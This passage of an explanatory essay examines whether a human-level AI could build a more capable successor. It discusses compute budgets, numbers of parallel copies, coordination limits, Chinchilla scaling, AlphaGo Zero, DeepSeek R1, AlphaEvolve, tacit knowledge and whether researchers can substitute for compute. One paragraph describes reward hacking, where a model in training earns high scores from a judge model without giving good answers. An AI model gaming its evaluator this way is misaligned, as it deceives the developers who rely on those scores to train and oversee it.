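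A rough calculation suggests that imitation does contribute something. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate that better software halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level about every 4.5 months. That amounts to a factor of 2^(12/4.5), or about 6, each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute that merely kept up with this general progress would match the leader after

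4.5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 15 months

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the measured lag of open models is four months, and even double that would be well under 15 months. Distillation and quick adoption of the leaders' newest ideas could explain why the lag is so short. The gap in compute per model could also be smaller than the gap in total spending, or open models' good test results may not carry over to other work.

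This evidence is about catching up, which doesn't require going further than the leader. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, and that every model at the front of its index in that period came from the United States. Companies that follow closely can eventually overtake the leader, but copying alone has not put them ahead.

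### How many researchers the copies would make

For a company that already has a human-level AI, running more instances is the most useful kind of copying. Chan and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how large a workforce one company could create this way. They start from the number of tokens OpenAI's chips could generate in a day, which they estimate at about 10¹³.

They then need to know how many tokens amount to a day's work by one researcher. For this they use a set of AI research tasks on which models had generated an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one figure by the other gives

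10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction in the number of tokens, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate depends on an expert-level system needing about as much compute to run as today's systems. It might well need more, since the 5 × 10⁵ tokens are what existing models wrote, whether or not their work was as good as an expert's. Suppose a system needed 100 times as many tokens to do a top researcher's daily work, and each token took ten times as much compute. The same chips would then support 20,000 researchers, which is still more than any of these companies employs. But a company would have to stop serving its customers to use all of its capacity for this. If it set aside a tenth, the number would fall to 2,000.

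So copies could plausibly far outnumber human researchers, but by how much depends on the cost of running them, which nobody knows yet. It is harder to estimate how much extra research they would do.

### Why a million copies may not do a million times the work

Each of twenty million copies of a system is no more capable than the original. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that it matters little whether a computer system consists of one agent or a hundred if it pursues its goals coherently as a whole. That is reasonable when asking what the system could do to the world. Copies matter to whether it could build a more capable successor because they might do the research that leads to one.

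For some problems, numbers help a great deal. Suppose one copy has a probability p of finding the answer, and anyone can recognise the answer once they see it. If n copies try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a thousand copies and 99% with five thousand. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their attempts are not independent. If none of them can think of the right approach, making more copies won't help.

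Chan and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they say that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. A 1999 chess game illustrates this. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by vote. The World played far better than its average member could have, largely because a few strong young players analysed the game in public and many others followed their advice, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves.

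Unlike the players in that game, who couldn't take back a bad move, copies of a single model doing research could try an idea on a small model and drop it if it failed. But the copies would have much less variety than the World, which had tens of thousands of different minds to draw on.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how far research can be divided among people working at the same time. A factory with twice the workers and machines can at least make twice as many goods, but two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would, because everyone can use an idea once someone has it. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can do different useful work and combine the results.

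Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. He proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the means of dividing and coordinating their work. Automation could make researchers plentiful very quickly, and coordination would then become the scarce input.

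AI research has both kinds of limits that Trammell describes. Many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. If a project needs ten week-long experiments in a row, it will take ten weeks no matter how many copies work on it, although they could test many variants each week. A company can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each weight in a model with 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

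The copies also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and decide who should try what. Trammell thinks the similarity of current copies is a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Engineers could probably reduce the problem by training the copies differently, and Trammell expects teams of AI systems could eventually be more varied than human teams.

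Copies have some advantages over people as colleagues, too. They can all start with the same background knowledge, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment records directly. They presumably won't leave to found a rival company. For these reasons Trammell expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he sees no reason to think the number would be unlimited.

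The need for compute adds to these difficulties. If a company replaced 2,000 researchers with 20 million copies but had no more chips for experiments, each copy would have one ten-thousandth of the experimental compute that each researcher had. Most copies would have to work on things that need few experiments, such as writing software, checking results or looking for errors in one another's plans.

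Trammell points out that researchers have barely studied where these limits lie. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. The problem could be, for example, making the training of a small language model more efficient.

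## Making a better system with methods already known

Copies of a human-level AI could build a more capable successor even if none of them ever had an original idea, provided they could read the literature, follow instructions, run tests and keep whatever works. They could train a larger model, train a model on the best of its own answers, or tune and recombine published techniques. AI developers have done all of these things, and the gains and costs of each differ a great deal.

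### Training a larger model

Developers can estimate what a larger model will gain before they build it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team then trained:

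L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error per token, measured by the penalty −ln p from pre-training. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can always predict what a person will write next. The term A / N^α is the extra error from having too few weights, and B / D^β is the extra error from having too little text. A and B set the size of these errors, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

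The team's published constants turned out to fit the data badly, because of rounding and because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND, an approximation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. With ten times as much compute, the best plan is to increase the weights and the text by about the same factor, √10 ≈ 3.16. The formula then predicts:

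| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Error from limited weights | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Error from limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Error that always remains | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Total error | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

The error falls by about 0.053, or 2.7%. Another tenfold increase would reduce it by only 0.035. These figures are extrapolations, because according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the reconstructed results stop at about 16 billion weights and 318 billion tokens. The larger model uses roughly 14 times as many of each. The original constants, before rounding, predict a fall of 0.067 for the first tenfold increase.

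A fall of 0.053 raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. This small difference multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the larger model assigns the actual text almost 200 times the probability. It is hard to say what this means for ability, because L averages over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. The advantage might come from better arithmetic, but it might equally come from better guesses about punctuation or an author's favourite phrases.

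On long tasks, a steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and at 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps may also come from the choice of measure. Larger models do worse on some tasks.

Chinchilla shows how much a small difference in error can matter. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute but had 280 billion weights and was trained on a quarter as much text. The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's error is only about 0.02 lower than Gopher's. But *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training* (Hoffmann, 2022), the conference version of the work, reports that Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, about 7 points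 more than Gopher.

Since the two models used the same compute, the gain came from dividing it better between weights and text. Researchers discovered the best ratio, about 20 tokens per weight, in 2022, and a system starting today can look it up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds under different ways of counting the weights. Developers who expect heavy use often depart from it on purpose, training a smaller model on much more text so that each answer costs less.

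The cost of a larger training run is easy to estimate roughly. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, repeating Chinchilla's training run would take about 408,000 chip-hours and cost $0.8 million. A run with ten times as much computation would cost $8 million, and one with a thousand times as much would cost $800 million. The largest run would also need 44 trillion tokens of text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

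If a human-level AI took three months to train and its makers then gave it a year in the same data centre, it could use this method to train one successor with four times as much compute. At Chinchilla's scale, that would lower the predicted error by about 0.034. The successor might well be more capable, but building it would require little more than competent engineering, and the AI's makers could have done the same by waiting nine months longer.

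### Learning from its own best answers

A model usually answers better if it can think for longer or search through several possibilities. Developers can use this to make training data. They give the model extra time or attempts at each problem, discard the answers that fail a check, and train the model on the rest. The new version answers better even without the extra time or attempts, and may do better still with them, so developers can repeat the process without a more capable teacher.

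AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that surpassed human players in three days, is the best-known historical case. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program also runs a search, using the network to explore possible continuations 1,600 times. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The program plays against itself until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

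(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

together with a small term that stops the weights from growing too large. The first part penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second part, summed over the possible moves, penalises the network for disagreeing with the search. Training thus makes the network's first guesses more like the results of careful search, and the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and used no human games. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human data and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

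The network's rating without search indicates how much it had learned from the search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the larger network reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Without looking ahead, it was almost as strong as the 2015 program, rated 3,144, that had used search to beat the European champion.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within 24 hours of training. At least in a game, a system that practised with a reliable check on its results could surpass one that imitated people.

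This practice took a great deal of compute. At 0.4 seconds per move and perhaps 200 moves per game, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take over 12 years. To finish in three days, the program would have had to play about 1,500 games at once.

Language models can learn in a similar way, as DeepSeek demonstrated with R1. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a preliminary model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Software checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format, and the training procedure compared its reward r with the rewards of the other answers in the group:

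advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one (ignoring the reward for format), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.7 and a wrong one gets −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so it can only learn to solve problems that it already solves occasionally.

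In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers as the final one. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

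For R1 itself, DeepSeek also trained directly on about 600,000 correct, readable answers, selected from several that an intermediate model wrote for each question. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation. Training on the combined set raised the AIME score from 74.0% for the previous intermediate version to 78.1%, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%.

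R1 scored only about 2 points higher than R1-Zero on this test, after several more stages of training. Those stages were partly meant to make the model more useful and its output easier to read, so they are a weak test of how long such a loop can continue. But they show that repeating the loop doesn't automatically produce another gain as large as the first.

Much of the first jump may also have come from what the model had already learned. DeepSeek thinks pre-trained models have substantial unused potential for reasoning, and it acknowledges that its training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Practice at reasoning cannot supply missing facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1-Zero scored 30.3% and R1 scored 30.1%.

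### Where answers can be checked

This method needs an easy, reliable way to check results, which exists for Go and competition mathematics but not for essays or research plans. A second model can judge the results instead, but the model in training can find ways to earn high scores without giving good answers, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided such judges for reasoning tasks for this reason. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training round, because longer use made reward hacking worse.

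A reliable check can still be too slow to use heavily in training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took so long, and its R1 model improved little over the earlier V3 on those tasks.

Genewein and colleagues report some evidence that performance levels off or even gets worse when developers train each model on the previous one's unchecked output. They expect better results where search or longer thinking has improved the answers first. Chan and colleagues consider it a key open question how far learning from checked attempts will spread beyond mathematics and coding. They consider AI research more promising than fields such as biology, where feedback may be slower and more expensive.

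A human-level AI could therefore use this method to build a successor that is better at mathematics, programming and perhaps parts of AI research. The successor might be no better at judging which research questions matter.

Training R1-Zero took little compute compared with pre-training. If its answers averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.6 × 10²² operations. Pre-training DeepSeek's base model, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 200 times as many. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than in pre-training, so the difference in chip time would be smaller. Such a large gap is also no longer typical at the frontier, where Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to match or overtake pre-training in compute use.

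### Searching for better code

A builder can also improve the programs that train and run a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates this kind of work. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple working program, and writes an evaluator, which is software that scores proposed programs. AlphaEvolve then uses language models to alter some of the better programs found so far. It runs the new programs, stores their scores, and uses the scores to choose which programs to alter next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model introducing variation and the evaluator determining which programs survive.

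Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains from using the system on Google's own computers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication (the main type of calculation in a neural network), which made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also found a program for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. In addition, it simplified a circuit for a future Google chip and made another widely used routine up to 32.5% faster.

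AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped to train the kind of model it depends on. But the gain was only a small increase in training speed. A 23% speed-up cuts a routine's running time by about 19%, so if this saved 1% of the total training time, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of that total. Making this routine faster could therefore save at most about 5% of the training time.

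Developers could spend the saving on a slightly longer training run to get a better model. At Chinchilla's scale, 1% more compute lowers the predicted error by less than 0.0003. About 229 savings of 1% would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Progress in AI has depended heavily on accumulating such small gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about three to six each year, and attribute this largely to many small changes. Each year's improvement is equivalent to between 110 and 180 savings of 1%.

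A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. In another project, a neural network had found workable solutions to 14% of electricity-grid problems, and the system helped raise that share to over 88%.

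The electricity example matters here because the resulting AI is more capable, not just faster, though only at one narrow task. All these figures come from Google, which was presenting its most successful projects, so they don't show how often the method fails. Google's 2025 report gives a better idea of the failure rate in mathematics. On over 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

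Those improvements also make it harder to distinguish applying known methods from having new ideas. For example, AlphaEvolve used a known search procedure to find a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, better than any method known for this case since 1969. A system without flashes of insight can still make discoveries if it can generate enough varied attempts and recognise a good one.

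Deciding what counts as a good solution still took people a lot of work. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. A human-level AI that matched those experts could presumably take over this work, but it would have to be at least as careful, since the search will exploit any mistake in the score.

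*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 test problems, with good results from models whose weights anyone can download. It beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems when all three had the same budget. Other groups can therefore reproduce much of the search itself. However, a new way of training large models takes much more compute to score than solutions to these problems do.

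### Code, data and cooperation

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, treats enlargement as a separate path and divides recursive improvement into three kinds, with names taken from evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes an AI's code or design, including the design of its chips, and AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is an example. "Memetic" improvement comes from data an AI has produced that saves effort later, such as proofs, tools or good answers. AlphaGo Zero improved this way while its design stayed fixed. A successor can learn from such data in training or look it up while working.

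"Cooperative" improvement comes from dividing work among specialists. This saves resources, which the group can use to grow and support even more specialised members. Humans have changed little genetically in recent history, so most of their gains in that time come from culture and cooperation. AI systems differ because engineers can change their designs quickly. Genewein and colleagues doubt that specialisation helps today's AI groups much, since their members are often the same general model with different instructions. Most of the benefit seems to come from working in parallel.

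This classification is useful because it includes improvements that do not change a model's weights. But cooperation fits the question least well, because better organisation does not make any single member more capable.

| Method | New ideas needed | Compute needed | Use without its own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the model | Almost none while the recipe keeps working | Very high, and each further gain costs more | Only by renting one, at great expense |
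| Train on checked answers | Few, once someone has written good problems and checks | Moderate for R1-Zero, very high for leading models now | Possible on rented chips with a downloadable model |
| Search over code | Few at the start, though the search may find some | Low if scoring is cheap, high if every test is a training run | Yes for small programs, with access to a language model |
| Organise many agents | Some, to make specialisation worthwhile | Depends on the number of agents | Possible for a small group |

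A builder could combine these methods by searching for faster training code, using the saved compute for a larger model, and then training that model on its own checked answers. This fits Chalmers's idea of an extendible method as long as the gains continue.

Without a data centre, a human-level AI would probably do best to start from an open model and improve it at tasks where results are easy to check. That could produce a specialist better than itself at those tasks. Building a system that is better than itself in general would probably take much more compute. Small savings from better training code would not be enough, because cutting training costs by 1%, though worth a great deal to Google, helps very little if the AI cannot pay for the other 99%.

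## What existing knowledge leaves to be found out

The general methods for making a better system are mostly public, but no builder can look up the recipe for the successor, because nobody has found it yet. Suppose a human-level system matches a top AI researcher. How much it has to discover depends on what it knows on the day it starts. Knowledge about building AI comes in four kinds:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Would the system have it? | How it could get the rest |
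|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The Chinchilla formula, or the weights of an open model | Yes | Reading |
| Private to a company | The mix of data behind a leading model | Only if the company shares it | Studying the company's products, or repeating the research |
| Unwritten skill | Seeing early that a training run is going wrong | In general yes, but not the tricks of one company's machines | Practice, and contact with people who have the skill |
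| Unknown to everyone | Whether a new recipe still works at ten times the size | No | Reasoning and experiment |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists several things companies can keep private: data, secret algorithms, and improvements that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. An outsider who learned of an improvement that depends on one company's machines might benefit little from it.

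An outsider could need much more compute than a company that keeps its methods secret. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said that a single company makes its use of compute about four times as efficient each year, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay. If a company kept two years of such gains to itself, an outsider would need 16 times as much compute to train an equally good model. The real gap is probably smaller, since rivals discover many of the same improvements.

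Companies may also stop selling their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for expecting internal use was that companies would fear helping competitors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these proportions may not be typical of the field. If companies do keep these models internal, a system outside those companies would have neither the recipe nor the model's answers to learn from.

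### What documents leave out

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied a well-known case of unwritten skill. A Canadian defence laboratory had invented a new kind of gas laser and published descriptions of it, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins found that none of them succeeded from written sources alone. Those who got a laser working had been in touch with a laboratory that already had one, and some attempts failed even with that contact. In one case, the builder had not realised that the length of the wires to an electrode mattered, and they were too long.

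Sometimes the people who write the instructions don't know what matters either. In the 2000s, American engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads that a factory in Tennessee had stopped making in 1989. They followed the old process, but the product was no good. They eventually worked out that an essential impurity in one of the original ingredients was missing from their cleaner modern ones. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered.

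AI research probably suffers less from this problem. A program's code contains every setting, even those nobody noticed were important, and a company can copy the code exactly. But it can do so without learning why the settings work or what to do when another change stops them from working. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found it nearly impossible to scale up one type of network with a simple, older training procedure that processed more than 128 examples at a time. They could not rule out that an untried combination of settings would have changed their results.

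A system that matches a top researcher would diagnose such problems equally well. It would still be new to a particular company's software and chips, as she would be on her first day. It could read the company's messages and records of failed runs far faster than she could, but it would have to learn anything nobody wrote down by asking people or trying things out.

### Thinking and experimenting

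The engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins doubts that intelligence can do much without contact with the world. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, quoted in *atb and the minecraft problem*, he writes that with few exceptions "learning new ideas and skills requires physically interacting with the world". His example is flying a helicopter, which a pilot learns by feeling how small movements of the controls change the flight. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly criticizes "thinkism", his term for the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing research and thinking about it.

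This argument is convincing for cells and helicopters. But an AI building another AI mostly needs to learn how programs behave, and it can learn that by running them. Hawkins accepts that an AI's body might be virtual, such as a program that moves around the internet by following links.

Hawkins also argues that growth cannot continue for ever, because it uses up matter, energy and time. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes this argument, in which he grants that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while. The argument therefore does not count against an AI building a single improved successor.

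People who disagree with Hawkins and Kelly need only claim that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments, not that thinking can replace experiments altogether. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 settings works, that all are equally likely, and that one experiment can reveal whether the right setting is in any chosen group. A researcher who tries the settings one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. One who tests half of the remaining settings each time will need at most 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nobody, however good at reasoning, can average fewer than log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 experiments without some further reason to favour particular settings.

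Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, so the saving in AI research could be much smaller. There is some evidence for a saving, though. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. A builder with that ability could skip testing many bad ideas, but would still have to test the good ones.

A direct test would give the same research problem to several groups of people or AI systems that differ in ability and compute. If able groups with little compute did as well as weaker groups with ten times as much, better reasoning would be reducing the need for experiments. If all groups with the same compute made about the same progress, Hawkins and Kelly would be closer to the truth. Researchers could also ask systems to predict the results of large training runs from the same small experiments,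 and check whether more capable systems predict more accurately.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A company has to divide its chips among running AI researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of compute for any of these jobs as a possible bottleneck. Copies of a human-level system could easily outnumber today's researchers. Much therefore depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments.

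Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They combine research compute K and research labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute. The number σ, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose γ is ½, and a company has 1,000 times as much labour but no more compute. The formula then gives:

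| σ | Increase in research effort | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and extra labour is useless |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Labour helps a little, then compute holds everything up |
| 1 | 32 times | The borderline case |
| 2.58 | 330 times | Labour can largely replace compute |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their spending between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money will use σ% more compute per employee. With 27 yearly observations, they found σ = 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

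They then tried a second version of the model. As leading models grow, a test that tells researchers something about them may have to grow too. So Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a company has a third as much compute for research as for training, it can't run even one full-size experiment. But if runs a thousandth of the size are equally informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run 333 of them. In this version, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

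The two estimates conflict because the first treats spending on compute as buying calculations, while the second treats it as buying full-size experiments. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Calculations were getting much cheaper relative to wages, so under the first estimate the companies were switching from an expensive input to a cheap one. But the leading models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves while the leading model needs four times as many, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Under the second estimate, the companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which makes sense only if they could not do without it.

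Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that companies use most of their compute for experiments. It also makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data cannot show how companies changed it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used another method, the estimate fell to 0.89, just on the other side of the borderline, although they describe the results as similar.

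Even if both estimates were sound, they would describe companies whose staff numbers changed gradually, so they would be a weak guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers. A low σ also wouldn't stop a human-level system from building a better successor. The system could do the research people did before, using the same experiments, in about the same time. According to Whitfill and Wu, the value of σ matters a great deal to whether software improvements alone could set off runaway growth.

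The second version also shows how a better reasoner could help. If a system could learn as much from runs at 1/10,000 of full size as people learn from runs at 1/1,000, x would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments.

### When small experiments predict large ones

An improvement can be tested with little compute if it saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues define the saving as a factor f(C), such that the new method needs only C / f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is 2 in both a small model and a large one, a builder can learn how much the improvement saves in the large model by testing it in the small one.

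In tests of many well-known improvements on models with fewer than 30 million weights, most raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each. A set of changes made since 2017 gave about the same proportional gain at every model size tested. Multiplying the separate gains together suggested that a modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. A builder that tests improvements one at a time could therefore greatly overestimate their combined effect.

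The efficiency gain from one large change, by contrast, grew with compute. In 2017, researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which gradually replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two and found the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient at a modest standard of accuracy, and 29 times as efficient at a stricter standard, which needs more compute. Extending the trend to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 gave a factor of several hundred.

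On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the reconstructed efficiency gains came from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla team's discovery of a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text, and both gains depend on size.

The figure for 2023 is an extrapolation over a very wide range. At 20 tokens per weight, a 29-million-weight model takes about 10¹⁷ operations to train, and the estimate for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10²², over 100,000 times as many. A small error in the slope would change the estimate a lot. The evidence that the advantage grows is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

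A single small test can lead a builder to discard a valuable design. A new design might be only 0.8 times as efficient as the current one at 10¹⁷ operations, but its relative efficiency might rise by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² operations it would then be 0.8 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 6 times as efficient. A builder who tested it only at 10¹⁷ would discard it. If the builder also tested it at 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, the relative efficiencies would be 0.36 and 0.53, and the rising trend would be a good reason to run a larger test. All three tests together would use about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as a run at 10²².

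Trends in small models can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. Two years later, the Chinchilla team showed that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow together. Later studies attributed the mistake to the models' small size, how the OpenAI team counted weights, and a training setting the team kept the same at every size. Capable researchers thus drew a wrong conclusion from careful small experiments, and it took larger ones to correct it.

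Small tests are even less useful when the small model cannot do the task at all. Reinforcement learning then has no successes to reward, so researchers learn almost nothing about whether the method would work on a stronger model.

### Data, slow feedback and long training runs

A builder with plenty of chips could still run out of training data, because the supply of internet text may not keep up with demand. Chan and colleagues point out that people may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Training on checked attempts is the main way around both problems. Better selection of existing text also helps by making the limited supply go further, though it doesn't add to that supply. Gundlach and colleagues report that most of the older web collections in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the makers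 of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

Slow feedback from the real world is harder to avoid. If a doctor wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, treating more patients at once will make the answer more precise, but the trial will still take five years. A builder could use old medical records or a simulation, provided someone has already collected the right information. It could also leave medicine until later, because a successor that was better at mathematics, programming and AI research would be more capable in the relevant sense even if it knew no more about heart attacks than its predecessor.

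Training runs can take three months or more, and faster thinking does not shorten them. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the wait. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training instead of starting again each time. They can also make training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. If efficiency doubles, a 90-day run takes 45 days, but the resulting model is no better than before, and training a better one would use some of the time saved. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. However, a three-month wait would only delay a single successor, not prevent it from being built.

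### One server and a frontier company

The resources B matter as much as the knowledge K. Suppose one copy of the system has all published knowledge and a server with eight chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Another copy works for a leading AI company that can use 100,000 such chips at once. Assume, in the first copy's favor, that it runs on other machines, leaving the whole server free for experiments.

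| | One server | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Time for a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations | About 3,100 years | 90 days |
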